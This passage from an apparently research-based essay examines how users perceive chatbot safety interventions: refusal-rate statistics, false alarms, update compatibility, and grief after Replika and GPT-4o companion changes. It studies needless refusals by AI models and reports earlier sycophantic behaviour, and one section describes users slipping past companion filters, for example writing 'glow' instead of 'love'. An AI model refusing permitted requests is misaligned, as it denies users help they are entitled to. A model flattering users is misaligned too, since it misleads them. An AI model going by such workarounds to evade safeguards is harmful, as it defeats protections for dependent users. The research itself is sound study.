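People are also likely to see changes that didn't happen. With a constant refusal rate of 5 per cent, the chance of three or more refusals in any given 20 conversations is 7.5 per cent. Someone who has one such conversation every evening has about 18 separate runs of 20 in a year, and a roughly three in four chance that at least one contains three or more refusals. During that run, the refusal rate would seem to have at least tripled.

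Pooling records should help, since 100 people with three conversations each would together have more than enough. But people tend to post about a chatbot when it has just refused them, so a collection of these posts will exaggerate the refusal rate. A better method would be to send a fixed set of requests every day, starting before any suspected change. Outside researchers can do this through an API, though it may have different safeguards from the consumer app. The provider is in a far better position because it has the records of all its users and knows when it changed the system.

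### False alarms and misses

People may also respond differently to a safeguard that is too strict than to one that is too lax, even if both make the same number of errors. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley studied this with 32 students in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006; published in *Human Factors* in 2007). The students used a joystick to track a moving target while watching a hard-to-read gauge. In three of the four groups, an automated voice aid warned of system failures, and the students knew in advance whether their aid was perfect, prone to false alarms or prone to misses.

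Each imperfect aid was right in 48 of 80 trials. One gave 32 false alarms but never missed a failure, so users could fully trust its silence. The other missed 32 failures but never gave a false alarm, so users could fully trust its warnings. The researchers distinguished compliance, or acting on an alarm, from reliance, or attending to other things while the alarm is silent. In principle, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and misses should reduce only reliance.

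As expected, students whose aid missed failures responded to its real alarms in 0.37 seconds on average, about as fast as those with a perfect aid. False alarms slowed the response to real alarms to 1.69 seconds and reduced reliance. Students who got false alarms tracked the target worse even while the aid was silent, apparently because they kept checking a gauge they could safely have ignored. They also detected failures less accurately and more slowly than students who had no aid.

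The experiment measured behaviour, not trust, and had only seven or eight students in each group. Dixon and colleagues suggested that false alarms might do more damage because they are more noticeable. In *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) made false alarms and misses equally noticeable and tested 68 people on a simulated task of preventing drone collisions. Trust fell by similar amounts with both kinds of error. Compliance was still lower with false alarms and reliance was lower with misses, so people responded to the kind of error they had seen. But the results give no reason to think false alarms are inherently worse for trust.

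With chatbots, the two kinds of error are rarely equally noticeable. A person who gets a refusal to a harmless question usually knows it was a mistake. A person who gets a dangerous answer that a safeguard should have stopped may find it helpful. False positives are therefore likely to cost a chatbot more trust than misses, even when the misses do more harm. (A hidden safeguard is an exception, because its false positives are hard to notice too.)

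Compliance matters most for safeguards that offer help. Suppose a chatbot shows a suicide hotline number whenever someone says work is killing them. If people respond to it as the students did to false alarms, they will be slower to take it seriously when they need it. Lowering the classifier's threshold would catch more people in danger, but it could make the message less effective for each of them. A provider that judges the threshold by users' complaints will mostly hear about unnecessary messages, since someone in danger who never saw the number is unlikely to report it.

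## What an update does to trust already built

Users learn the limits of one version of a system, so a better version can leave an experienced user worse off. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, imagine a doctor who uses an AI system to predict which patients will soon be back in hospital, so that she can offer them a costly support programme. The system is right 95 per cent of the time, and after a year she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is right 98 per cent of the time but, without her knowing, makes errors on elderly patients.

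Suppose the old version makes the wrong recommendation for 50 of 1,000 patients, all of them younger. The doctor checks the recommendations for younger patients and catches four errors in five, so 10 wrong decisions get through. The new version is wrong for only 20 patients, but all of them are elderly, and the doctor accepts recommendations for elderly patients without checking them. All 20 wrong decisions get through, twice as many as before, even though the system makes fewer than half as many errors.

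### A better Marvin

Bansal and colleagues tested this with the assembly-line game and its AI adviser, Marvin. Marvin was right 80 per cent of the time for the first 75 of each player's 150 rounds, and then an update raised this to 85 per cent. Before the update, Marvin's errors followed a rule based on two features of an object, such as getting blue squares wrong. For one group of players, the rule stayed the same. For a second group, it narrowed, for example to small blue squares, so Marvin made no new errors. For a third group, the rule changed to cover objects that Marvin used to get right.

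The second group's update, which was compatible with what players had learned, raised their earnings. The third group's incompatible update reduced earnings below those of players who got no update, so players did better with a worse assistant that they understood. Both groups' new rules had three features, so the number of features can't explain the difference.

The payoffs help explain this. As before, accepting good advice earned 4 cents and accepting bad advice cost 16. A player who knew the old rule perfectly would accept 80 per cent of the time and average 3.2 cents a round. A player who then learned the new rule perfectly would average 3.4 cents. Over the remaining 75 rounds, that improvement was worth at most 15 cents, less than the 16 cents lost by accepting Marvin's bad advice once. If all the new errors fell outside the old rule, a player who kept using the old rule would average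 only 0.2 cents a round (0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16).

The disruption was temporary, since performance stabilised again later in the game. The game also penalised errors heavily by design, whereas an unnecessary refusal from a chatbot usually does much less harm. A confident wrong answer on a subject where the old version was reliable is closer to an error in the game. Frequent updates would do more damage, because users might face a new rule before they had learned the last one.

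### Measuring compatibility

A compatible update, in the strict sense, gets right everything that the old version got right. Few updates manage this, so Bansal and colleagues define a compatibility score:

C(h₁, h₂) = Σ A(x, h₁(x)) · A(x, h₂(x)) ÷ Σ A(x, h₁(x))

Here h₁ is the old version, h₂ is the new one, and the sums run over the cases x in a test set. A is 1 if a version's action is appropriate in that case and 0 if it isn't. The score is the share of the cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. It is 1 if the update introduces no new errors and 0 if the new version fails on all of those cases.

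For example, a provider might test two versions of a safeguard on the same 100 harmless requests. The old version handles 80 properly and wrongly refuses 20. The new version handles 85 properly, but these include only 68 of the original 80.

| | New version treats properly | New version refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version treated properly | 68 | 12 | 80 |
| Old version refused | 17 | 3 | 20 |
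| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

Compatibility is 68 ÷ 80 = 0.85. The provider sees mistaken refusals fall from 20 to 15. But a user who had learned to send only the 80 requests that worked now gets 12 failures, so that user's failure rate rises from zero to 15 per cent. The user has probably given up on the 17 requests that the update fixed, and won't discover the improvement without trying them again.

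A score of 0.85 here is what chance alone would produce. If the new version's failures were unrelated to the old version's, it would handle 85 per cent of any group of requests properly, and 85 per cent of 80 is 68. The lowest possible score with these totals is 0.81. A compatibility score therefore means little unless the provider also gives the accuracy of both versions.

Bansal and colleagues tested how compatible ordinary training is by training classifiers on 200 examples and then training replacements on 5,000. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (guessing scores 0.5). The table gives averages over 500 runs.

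| Prediction | Type of classifier | Old performance | New performance | Compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | Logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Loan default | Logistic regression | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Death in hospital | Logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Reoffending | Neural network | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Loan default | Neural network | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
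| Death in hospital | Neural network | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

Every replacement performed better, yet one of them failed on 60 per cent of the cases that its predecessor had got right, a score of 0.40. If that replacement was right at least as often as its predecessor, the predecessor was right at most 62.5 per cent of the time, so it wasn't reliable to begin with. (The ROC measure concerns ranking, so a classifier can improve on it and still be right less often.) The jump from 200 to 5,000 examples was large, so an update to a mature product may cause fewer new errors than these scores imply.

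Standard training takes no account of what the old version got right. Bansal and colleagues add a penalty called dissonance, D, to the usual training loss, L:

L′ = L + λD, where D = [h₁(x) = y] · L(x, y, h₂)

The loss L grows as the new version gives less probability to the right answer, y. The square bracket equals 1 if the old version got the case right and 0 otherwise, so the penalty applies only to cases where an error would be new. The developer sets the size of the penalty with λ. When λ is 1, the loss on those cases counts double.

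In these three domains, developers could generally gain some compatibility with little loss of performance, but high compatibility meant a larger loss. Two other penalties, which trained the new version to imitate the old version's probabilities, worked less well. One of them encouraged the new version to copy the old one's mistakes too.

The score treats every case alike, whether or not anyone relied on the system's answer. Bansal and colleagues also define a looser standard, under which an update only has to preserve the correct answers that a particular user trusted the system to give. The doctor loses little from new errors on patients she checks anyway. But a provider with millions of users can hardly train a version for each person's habits, so the general score is more practical for chatbots.

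### Successive versions of language models

When a new version of a language model gets a case wrong that the old version got right, researchers call it a negative flip. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, define the negative flip rate so that it equals one minus the compatibility score. They compared successive versions of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In one example, the models were asked for the loudest animal on Earth. Qwen2.5 gave the expected answer, the blue whale, but Qwen3 chose the howler monkey.

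The five updates in the main comparison raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 percentage points. But on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, each update broke 10 to 17 of the 43 to 125 solutions that the old model had got right. Compatibility was therefore at most 0.92 for all five.

Sheng and Lu also checked whether the new errors fell where the old model had been unsure. The errors tended to fall there on multiple-choice questions, but on HumanEval the old model's confidence predicted them little better than chance. Users therefore can't assume that an update will cause new errors only in subjects where the old version seemed unsure.

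A small average gain can hide large changes in both directions. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten times each. Accuracy rose from 44.9 to 47.7 per cent, but by Cacioli's measure the new model was reliably better on 306 questions and reliably worse on 254. Shuffling the version labels could produce as many losses, so that count alone is weak evidence. But on these questions, the number of correct answers typically changed by nine out of ten attempts, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Qwen3 improved in economics, physics and psychology but declined in law, so a person who used it mainly for legal questions might well have found it worse.

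Chance also makes compatibility harder to measure. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave different answers 2.8 and 7.0 per cent of the time when the same version was asked again. A provider could therefore record some negative flips without having changed anything. Sheng and Lu reduced this problem by always choosing the most probable token. However, when Cacioli compared two versions of Llama, asking each question once in this way missed 42 per cent of the questions whose success rate had reliably changed.

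Users can't assume that each version of a model will be stricter than the last. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), newer GPT and Claude models gave far fewer default refusals than their predecessors, while a newer Qwen model gave more. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared tests of GPT-5 from October 2025 with another team's results from August, obtained through the API under the same model name, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed. A difference in testing might explain this, but that is less likely because the two sets of results for GPT-4o were roughly the same.

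An update can also cause problems for a user who has learned to correct for a system's bias. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured how severely models mark essays, and found that severity shifted in all five version changes it tested, including updates to Claude, but in no consistent direction. A teacher who knew that one version marked harshly could add a few points to every essay, but after an update this correction might make the marks less accurate.

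Developers have tried to limit negative flips in several ways. Cacioli cites a 2024 adapter that reduced them by up to 40 per cent. Sheng and Lu tried sending the 10 per cent of requests most at risk back to the old model. The old model also got some requests wrong that the new one would have answered correctly, so only one of the three cases they discuss showed a clear overall gain, of 1.8 percentage points. In a chatbot, sending requests back would also add another switch between models for users to anticipate.

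The method in *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) is closer to a safeguard. It lets a finished model decline questions that have no answer, and sets the threshold for declining by how many of the model's correct answers would be lost. A provider could tune a new refusal classifier the same way, by deciding in advance how many previously good answers it may block.

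### Surprises after an update

In aviation, an automation surprise occurs when an automatic system does something its operators did not expect, for example because it changed mode without their noticing. Software updates can surprise drivers too. *What Lies Beneath?* (Mohanty, Lim and Luther, 2023) reports that after Tesla released a new test version of its Full Self-Driving software in September 2023, one driver had to intervene to avoid a crash when the car swerved towards a highway median at high speed. Several other drivers reported similar problems. A few reports can't show whether the new version was more dangerous overall, but a driver who had learned to relax on the highway would have been badly prepared for that swerve.

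Mohanty and colleagues also tested whether people notice when a model changes. They asked 252 people to match portraits from the American Civil War using a face-recognition system that ran either a 2017 model or a better 2021 one, chosen at random for each search. After each search, participants judged whether the model was the same as last time. They were right 48.87 per cent of the time, about as often as if they had guessed, even though the old model returned 378 results on average and the new one 20. They reported a change in 57 per cent of cases where the model had changed and in 62 per cent of cases where it hadn't.

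Participants rated the new model as more accurate even though they did not know that the system had changed. But the improvement helped them only slightly. They found 63 per cent of the true matches in their results with the new model and 56 per cent with the old one, and made about as many false identifications with both.

Each person did only eight searches, mostly with different photographs, and had no long experience of either model. Someone who has used a chatbot for a year might notice more. But the participants knew they were looking for changes, while most chatbot users are thinking about something else. A user who doesn't suspect an update may mistake new errors for bad luck and keep relying on the old rule.

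### When only the explanation changes

An update can also change the reasons a system gives for its decisions without changing the decisions themselves. In *Watch Out for Updates*, Wang and Yin (2023) gave people 30 prediction tasks and an AI assistant that named the two features behind each of its predictions. After 15 tasks, they announced an update. The updated versions all made the same predictions, but some named the same features as before and others named different ones. In one experiment, 361 people judged whether mushrooms were poisonous. In two others, a total of 806 people predicted whether borrowers would default.

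The new explanations had no reliable effect on how often people followed the assistant. They changed what people said about it only in the loan experiments, where participants could judge the explanations by common sense. Satisfaction rose by 0.38 standard deviations when the assistant switched from citing things like a borrower's home state to citing income and credit scores, and fell by about as much when it switched the other way. Stated trust moved in the same directions, though less clearly.

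The effects were larger among people who had correctly answered questions about how the old version worked. When the new explanations made less sense, their satisfaction fell by 0.61 standard deviations and their trust by 0.52. This fits Hatherley's worry that updates are hardest on the people who know a system best, although 15 tasks is not long experience.

People who perceived a bigger change in the explanations also tended to think the new version was more accurate, though they had no feedback on its accuracy. Wang and Yin suspect that people assume an update is an improvement. The GPT-4o protesters did not assume this, but users without strong feelings about the old version may be slow to suspect that an update has made the AI worse at something.

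The results also suggest that rewording a chatbot's refusals could change what users say about it without changing how much they rely on it. Surveys of trust after an update may therefore be a poor guide to calibration.

### Changes a provider means to make

Many safety updates are meant to change old behaviour. If a chatbot has been giving dangerous answers, the next version should stop giving them.

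The compatibility score counts only the cases that the old version handled appropriately, so correcting a dangerous answer does not lower it. GPT-5-mini recognised a teenager's self-harm in conversations where GPT-4o had sometimes missed it, which was an improvement even for a user who was used to GPT-4o.

But somebody has to decide what counts as appropriate. Suppose a provider decides that its chatbot should no longer discuss medication doses, which it used to do accurately. The old answers are wrong under the new policy, so the update can score a perfect 1, even though every refusal would be a new failure under the old policy. The user's expectations are equally out of date either way. A training penalty for departing from the old answers would preserve what the provider wants to remove, so the compatibility argument gives no reason to keep them. It does give the provider a reason to warn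 users, if warnings help.

The argument applies fully to accidental changes. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) uses the term "behavioral drift" for unintended changes that can break what an application relies on, including refusals of requests that the model used to accept. Such a refusal has no safety benefit to offset the harm it does.

Many changes are partly intended. A provider that lowers a classifier's threshold to catch more suicidal messages intends the stricter policy but not the extra false positives. Under the compatibility argument, those false positives are a drawback, which the provider may reasonably accept. The compatibility score can't be used to decide whether the provider should accept them, because a needless hotline number and a missed suicidal message each count as one error. Separate scores for harmless and dangerous requests would be more useful, and would show whether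 an update had started to miss dangers the old version caught.

Protecting old behaviour can also weaken new safeguards. According to *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), negative flips are most likely when developers add categories to a classifier, as a provider might when it starts screening for a new kind of risk. Training that protects the old categories can leave the classifier worse at recognising the new ones.

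A provider can separate intended changes from accidental ones by listing, before an update, which requests it means to treat differently. It can then compare the two versions on a fixed set of requests. *RADE* (2026) proposes measuring the share of requests for which the type of outcome changes, for example from an answer to a refusal:

drift = Pr[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)]

Here gₜ(x) is version t's outcome for request x. In the worked example, 12 requests went from an answer to a refusal and 17 went the other way, so drift was 29 per cent for a net gain of five requests. *RADE* treats the changed requests as cases to inspect, since a change may be an improvement. The provider could check each change against its list and investigate any it had not planned. The measure does not detect changes in an answer's content or tone, so it would miss a chatbot that still replies to someone's account of a bad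 day but without its usual sympathy.

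## What happens to attached users when a companion changes

A chatbot can become less sympathetic while its answers stay accurate. Someone who uses it for recipes may not notice, but someone who treats it as a friend or partner may feel they have lost someone. Researchers have documented a lot of grief and anger after changes like this. They know much less about how many people are harmed, how badly, or for how long, because most of the evidence comes from posts by people who were upset enough to write them.

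### Replika in February 2023

The best-studied case is Replika, a companion app made by Luka. Until early 2023, subscribers could flirt and role-play sexually with their companions, and roughly half of all users were in a romantic relationship with theirs. Then the companions began to answer such advances with "let's change the subject". Luka had not warned anyone, so users did not know why their companions had changed or whether the change would last.

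*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) dates the change to 3 February, when Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that the app let minors access sexually inappropriate content. The company had 20 days to comply or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue. It tightened its age checks and removed erotic role-play for users everywhere. Replika's founder, Eugenia Kuyda, told users that the filters would stay.

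On Reddit, users wrote about sexual rejection and heartbreak, and moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. Users who believed the filters were permanent mourned for weeks. On 24 March, seven weeks after the order, Luka let everyone who had joined before 1 February return to their original companion, with erotic role-play restored. The company's chief executive said that the only way to make up for some users' loss was to give them their partners back "exactly the way they were".

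The order, the removal, the outcry and the restoration are all documented. It is plausible that the order caused the removal, but this is an inference. The order concerned Italians' data and children's access, so it does not by itself explain why adults in other countries lost the feature. There is better evidence that the removal distressed users, because many of them named it as the reason they were upset. Their posts can't show whether it made anyone ill.

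### How attached Replika's users were

In De Freitas and colleagues' first study, 101 people from Replika's Reddit forums rated eight relationships for closeness, support and satisfaction, including those with a stranger, a colleague, a close friend, a close relative, a brand they often bought and their Replika. Replika scored higher than everything except the relative on all three measures. The abstract says that users felt closer to Replika than to their best human friend, but the survey asked about "your close friend", which is a slightly weaker comparison. The respondents also felt about as close to human colleagues as to apps and brands, so they may have been more withdrawn than most people.

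The second study surveyed 120 Replika users, recruited with help from Replika's chief executive. They imagined that seven things had ceased to exist and rated how much they would mourn each from 0 to 100. On average, they expected to mourn Replika (64.0) more than a favourite brand (46.6) but less than a pet (74.8). These differences were 0.57 and 0.45 standard deviations (Cohen's d), respectively. But users expected to be no more disappointed by losing Replika than by losing their favourite app (74.9 and 75.4).

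These are strong attachments, but both samples came from Replika's online communities, where the most devoted users gather. The second study also asked people to predict how they would feel if their companion vanished, whereas users in February 2023 still had one that replied.

### Posts before and after the filters

In the third study, De Freitas and colleagues collected 12,793 posts that users wrote on Replika forums in January and February 2023. They used one language model to label each post as positive, negative or neutral and another to label its main emotion.

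| | Before 3 February | From 3 February |
|---|---|---|
| Posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
| Posts mentioning mental health concerns | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |
| Posts mentioning a refund | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |

Forum activity quadrupled, so the share of negative posts is more informative than the count. The daily share rose by an average of 11 percentage points. It did not rise in the same weeks of 2022, or after a different Replika update in June 2023. The differences from those two periods were large (d = 1.84 and 1.87), but they compare days of forum activity, not people, so they aren't comparable to the figures for mourning. The negativity lasted nearly a month, almost to the end of the data.

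The evidence on mental health is much weaker. The share of posts containing phrases from a word list, such as "I feel alone", rose fivefold, but only to about one post in 150. Two of the researchers read 100 posts about serious effects such as depression. Of these, 34 explicitly mentioned a mental health struggle, and 32 blamed it on changes in Replika. Of 100 posts that the software had labelled sad, 65 explicitly expressed sadness and 60 linked it to those changes. The automatic labels therefore overstated the amount of distress, but nearly all the people who were clearly distressed attributed it to the changes.

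Posts labelled joyful increased too. Many turned out to be jokes, irony, memories of the old companion or tips for getting round the filters.

The posts came from 3,784 accounts, fewer than two in a thousand of the roughly 2.5 million active users Replika had at the time. The other users may have been indifferent, or just as upset but silent. Using 3 February as the dividing line also adds some uncertainty, because news of the Italian order could have prompted posts by itself, and Luka may have adjusted the filters several times afterwards.

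### Identity discontinuity

De Freitas and colleagues attribute the grief to identity discontinuity, the sense that the companion is no longer the same one. The idea comes from research on how people decide whether someone is still the same person. People see changes in morality or personality as more disruptive to identity than memory loss, even in a loved one with a neurodegenerative disease. On this account, a companion that remembered every detail of a user's life but turned cold could feel like a stranger.

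A configurative change, as Fabes and colleagues call it, leaves the model untouched but can still alter the traits by which users recognise a companion.

In the fourth study, an experiment, De Freitas and colleagues recruited 499 people through Prolific, an online service for finding research participants, and kept the 320 who actually used companion apps. Participants imagined that their own companion had been updated that day. The researchers randomly assigned them to imagine either that nothing had changed or that the companion had lost interest in deep conversation, rejected attempts to spend time together and become cold. Some participants in each group also read that they could go back to the earlier version.

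The fifth study tested how 302 users reacted to improvements in a companion. In one scenario, the companion understood language better. In another, it could talk to thousands more people at once and was deeply in love with over 600 of them. The table shows average mourning in both studies, again on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Study | Imagined update | Mourning |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth | No change | 8.5 |
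| Fourth | No change, with an option to go back | 16.2 |
| Fourth | Companion turns cold | 50.6 |
| Fourth | Companion turns cold, with an option to go back | 39.0 |
| Fifth | No change | 13.9 |
| Fifth | Better understanding of language | 21.4 |
| Fifth | Able to talk to and love many more users | 40.0 |

Coldness accounted for about a third of the variation in mourning (η² = 0.34). The option to go back to the earlier version reduced mourning after a cold update (d = 0.44), but mourning remained well above the level seen when nothing had changed. When nothing had changed, the option slightly raised mourning, perhaps because it made people suspect a hidden difference. Among the improvements, better language had a small effect (d = 0.36), and the companion having other loves had a large effect (d = 1.01).

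Identity discontinuity statistically explained nearly all of the effect of coldness. Coldness raised mourning by about 32 points, averaged over both versions of the scenario. The estimated effect through identity discontinuity was 31.3 points (95 per cent confidence interval 22.8 to 39.4) for mourning and 36.9 points (29.7 to 43.7) for devaluation, or thinking less of the product.

This evidence from De Freitas and colleagues is weaker than it looks. They randomly assigned the update, but not the sense that the companion had changed. Participants rated that sense on the same page as their mourning, so feeling bereaved might have led them to agree that the original companion was gone. The researchers also replaced their preregistered analysis, partly because the simpler model gave larger coefficients.

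Discontinuity can't be the whole explanation either. Better language raised perceived discontinuity by 27 points but mourning by only 7.5, so people could see a companion as different without mourning the old one much. They seem to mind most when the new companion is worse to them. In supplementary studies, people thought a companion's identity changed more when it lost erotic role-play or turned cold than when it lost its facial expressions. Discontinuity also increased mourning more among users who had invested more, as measured by their subscriptions.

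The paper overstates its results when it presents ratings of imagined mourning as causal evidence that updates can damage mental health, which neither experiment measured. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) describes a larger study that combined 54,861 online posts with seven surveys of 1,452 people and also found that some users experience a major update as the loss of a relationship.

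### How much attached users talk about model changes

Many people now form these attachments with general chatbots. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) studied r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit community for people with AI partners. Of the 1,506 top-ranked posts collected from December 2024 to August 2025, 36.7 per cent mentioned ChatGPT or OpenAI and 1.6 per cent mentioned Replika.

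Software grouped the posts into six themes. One of them, coping with model updates and loss, contained 16.7 per cent of the posts, or about 252. Within this theme, 27 per cent of the posts concerned rupture and bereavement, which is about 68 posts, or 4.5 per cent of the sample. The paper describes the 27 per cent as a share "of all discussions", but the shares for the theme's five topics add up to 100 per cent, so the figure must refer to the theme alone.

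Some of these posts describe severe distress. One person wrote of crying uncontrollably when a chatbot that had played their husband for ten months rejected them for the first time. Another had applied for 13-hour shifts to pay for access to GPT-4o. These accounts resemble those Lai found in the #keep4o protest.

Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Lovers*, returned to the same community after GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4o. They collected 41,867 posts and comments and used software to sort 2,000 threads by topic. They report that 33.4 per cent of discussions concerned reactions to model changes and ways of coping with them. That figure combines 283 threads of reactions with 385 threads of technical advice, much of it about memory, prompts and everyday use. The reactions alone make up 14 per cent, close to the earlier study's 17 per cent, although the samples and sorting methods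 differ.

Most of those reactions were about safety interventions. Of the 283 threads, 187 discussed refusals, guardrails or automatic rerouting to safety models, and 62 discussed how model changes affected companions' replies.

The safety threads were also more negative. Lee and colleagues used a standard word list to score the words in each thread for pleasantness. Threads about rerouting scored lowest of any topic, 1.12 standard deviations below the other threads, while threads about changed replies were 0.31 below. The pattern remained when the researchers removed each topic's most typical words. People complaining about anything tend to use unpleasant words, so the scores do not measure how badly anyone was hurt. Still, safety routing appears to have angered this community more than the general effects of a new model did.

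The community's tone had been slowly improving before the release of GPT-5, but then began to decline, by about 0.03 over 100 days on a scale from 0 to 1. Lee and colleagues treat the release as the turning point, but OpenAI confirmed its safety routing only a month later. Because the tone changed so little immediately after the release, the routing may explain part of the decline.

### Blaming the company and moving the companion

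Lee and colleagues also surveyed 43 people with AI companions and interviewed 13. Participants generally saw a change as something the company had done to the companion. They described companions as censored, silenced or "lobotomized", and some thought the guardrails existed to protect companies from liability. The person with the chatbot husband felt its refusal as a rejection, then blamed the people who had changed GPT-4o in the same post.

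Blaming the company is more accurate than supposing that the companion has lost interest. But users who blame the company can also mistakenly believe that the original companion is still there behind the filter. If the provider has replaced the model, there may be no original companion to recover. A user who believes the original is still there could distrust the company but trust the companion's advice as much as before.

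Many of the people interviewed tried to move their companion by copying its stored memories and custom instructions from ChatGPT to Claude, Grok, Gemini, Le Chat or a model on their own computer. One found that the companion said the same things on Grok as before, only "a little less poetic". Others doubted that the companion would survive the move. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) is a six-month study of 18 Americans who used chatbots for emotional support. One participant had built a romantic partner in ChatGPT. After OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, he tried to move her to another service and called the result "a xerox of a Xerox".

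Those who stayed found ways round the safeguards. Some repeated phrases from earlier conversations to bring back the old personality. Others stated in their instructions that they knew the relationship was a simulation, and one wrote "glow" instead of "love" to avoid triggering a filter. Thirteen interviews are too few to show how common these workarounds are, but if they are common, a safeguard aimed at emotional dependence could miss the most dependent users or send them to a provider with fewer safeguards. Several interviewees praised Grok for having relatively few.

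### Thirty disruptions compared

*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) identified 30 occasions across the industry between February 2023 and May 2026 when a platform altered, restricted or ended its users' companions. Safety or compliance with laws and other outside rules was a reason in 15 cases. In 20, the company did not adequately explain the change beforehand, and in 22 it offered no practical help, such as a way to export conversations.

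For 19 of these events, Do and colleagues analysed 7.1 million posts and comments from Reddit communities devoted to the platforms, covering the 90 days before each event and the 14 days after. They used forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa as comparisons to account for wider trends. Signs of anxiety, stress and suicidal thoughts rose immediately after a disruption, as did the emotional intensity of grief-related language. Several of these increases were larger when a change removed or severely restricted something the relationship depended on. A lack of practical help was also associated with worse reactions on several measures.

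This evidence is the broadest available and makes it unlikely that the Replika reaction was unique. But the events are not a fair sample of updates. Except for shutdowns and complete losses of access, Do and colleagues included a change only if there was a record of users reacting badly to it. The average reaction to an ordinary update is therefore probably milder than in these cases.

The measurements of distress also need careful interpretation. The software used to detect suicidal thoughts was trained on posts from communities such as r/SuicideWatch, and similar tools had been about 90 per cent accurate in earlier tests. If one post in 100 expresses suicidal thoughts, and the software is right 90 per cent of the time about both kinds of post, it would correctly flag 9 posts out of 1,000 and wrongly flag 99. About eleven of every twelve flagged posts would then be false alarms. A rise in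 flagged posts could still reflect a real rise in suicidal thoughts if the rate of false alarms stayed the same. But posts saying that a companion has died may trigger more false alarms just when the disruption occurs.

None of these studies gave the same people a clinical assessment before and after a change. This would be difficult for researchers, who rarely know in advance when a company will alter its product, but the company could invite a random sample of users to complete a standard depression questionnaire before an update and again some months later.

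### The change or its suddenness

Even a well-measured increase in distress would not show what a provider should have done differently. Replika's users lost, without warning, a feature that many had paid for. The refusals came in the companion's own voice, and for weeks nobody could be sure how long they would last. An announcement would have warned users, but they would still have lost the feature.

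Do and colleagues coded the quality of communication separately from the severity of the change, which should help to separate their effects. The cases most relevant to safety interventions are five restrictions on what companions could discuss and Replika's removal of erotic role-play. All six seriously restricted the relationship and came without adequate warning, so there is no properly announced restriction of this kind to compare them with. De Freitas and colleagues did not vary the amount of warning in their experiments either, since every imagined update happened the same day.

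Two other cases suggest that users can grieve even when they are warned. Soulmate, a companion app, gave users about a week's notice before shutting down. The researcher Jaime Banks collected accounts from 58 of them, and most described a complicated emotional loss, often in terms of a death. Character.AI, a platform for talking to invented characters, announced in October 2025 that it would bar under-18s from open-ended chat by late November, starting with a limit of two hours a day. Some users still found the loss highly distressing. Neither case shows how much worse a sudden end would have been.

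Uncertainty about whether a companion is gone may itself harm users. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) calls this kind of grief ambiguous, because a user can believe that an update has killed a companion and still open the app and talk to it. Replika's users were in that position for seven weeks. Do and colleagues report that the same research found people's reactions depended partly on how final they thought the change was and whether they felt they could do anything about it.

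Nobody has established how long the harm lasts. Two weeks of Reddit posts can't show whether the decline was lasting or whether some people were eventually better off. The man in Vecchione and colleagues' study who had built a romantic partner sometimes talked to the chatbot for hours. When he cut back, he noticed something like withdrawal and concluded that he had been addicted. For someone like him, distress after a forced change might be a side effect of ending a harmful habit, or a sign that the provider had ended it too abruptly.

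### Users who welcomed a change

Some attached users preferred the new version. In Lee and colleagues' survey, one respondent liked GPT-5's manner better because it was not "overblown". Another praised their companion for thinking more clearly and no longer being "mindlessly sycophantic". Changes such as larger memory limits and new ways to communicate tended to deepen relationships.

These respondents liked the reduction in flattery, but the same change may have led someone in Pataranutaporn and colleagues' sample to call GPT-5 "kinda heartless". Forum posts can't show which reaction was more common, because r/MyBoyfriendIsAI exists to support these relationships and people who have given up on a companion may leave the forum.

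## Does telling users about an intervention help?

The most relevant restrictions in the companion cases all came without a proper warning, so those cases don't show how much one would have helped. Better evidence comes from experiments on refusals and updates, and from what happened when OpenAI and Anthropic began telling users more.

Notifying users when a safeguard acts on their request lets them judge that reply accordingly. Announcing an update alerts all users that what they have learned about the system may be out of date. Explaining the reason for an intervention may help users predict the next one, or at least keep them from taking this one personally. A company can do any of these without the others.

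### The refusals people like best

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied how the wording of a refusal affects the person who gets it. They recruited 480 people in the United States through Prolific, and each person asked each of four chatbots two harmless-sounding questions, such as a request for classic jokes. The researchers gave the person an innocent motive for one question, such as compiling a light-hearted book, and a malicious motive for the other, such as finding jokes that could offend certain groups.

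GPT-4o had written all the replies in advance. In each pair, one question got a full answer and the other got some form of refusal. Over the four chatbots, each person saw four styles of refusal once each:

- a direct refusal ("I can't answer that")
- a refusal with a reason
- a redirection, which declines but offers information on a safer related topic
- partial compliance, which gives general information, leaves out anything a person could act on, and never mentions that it is leaving anything out

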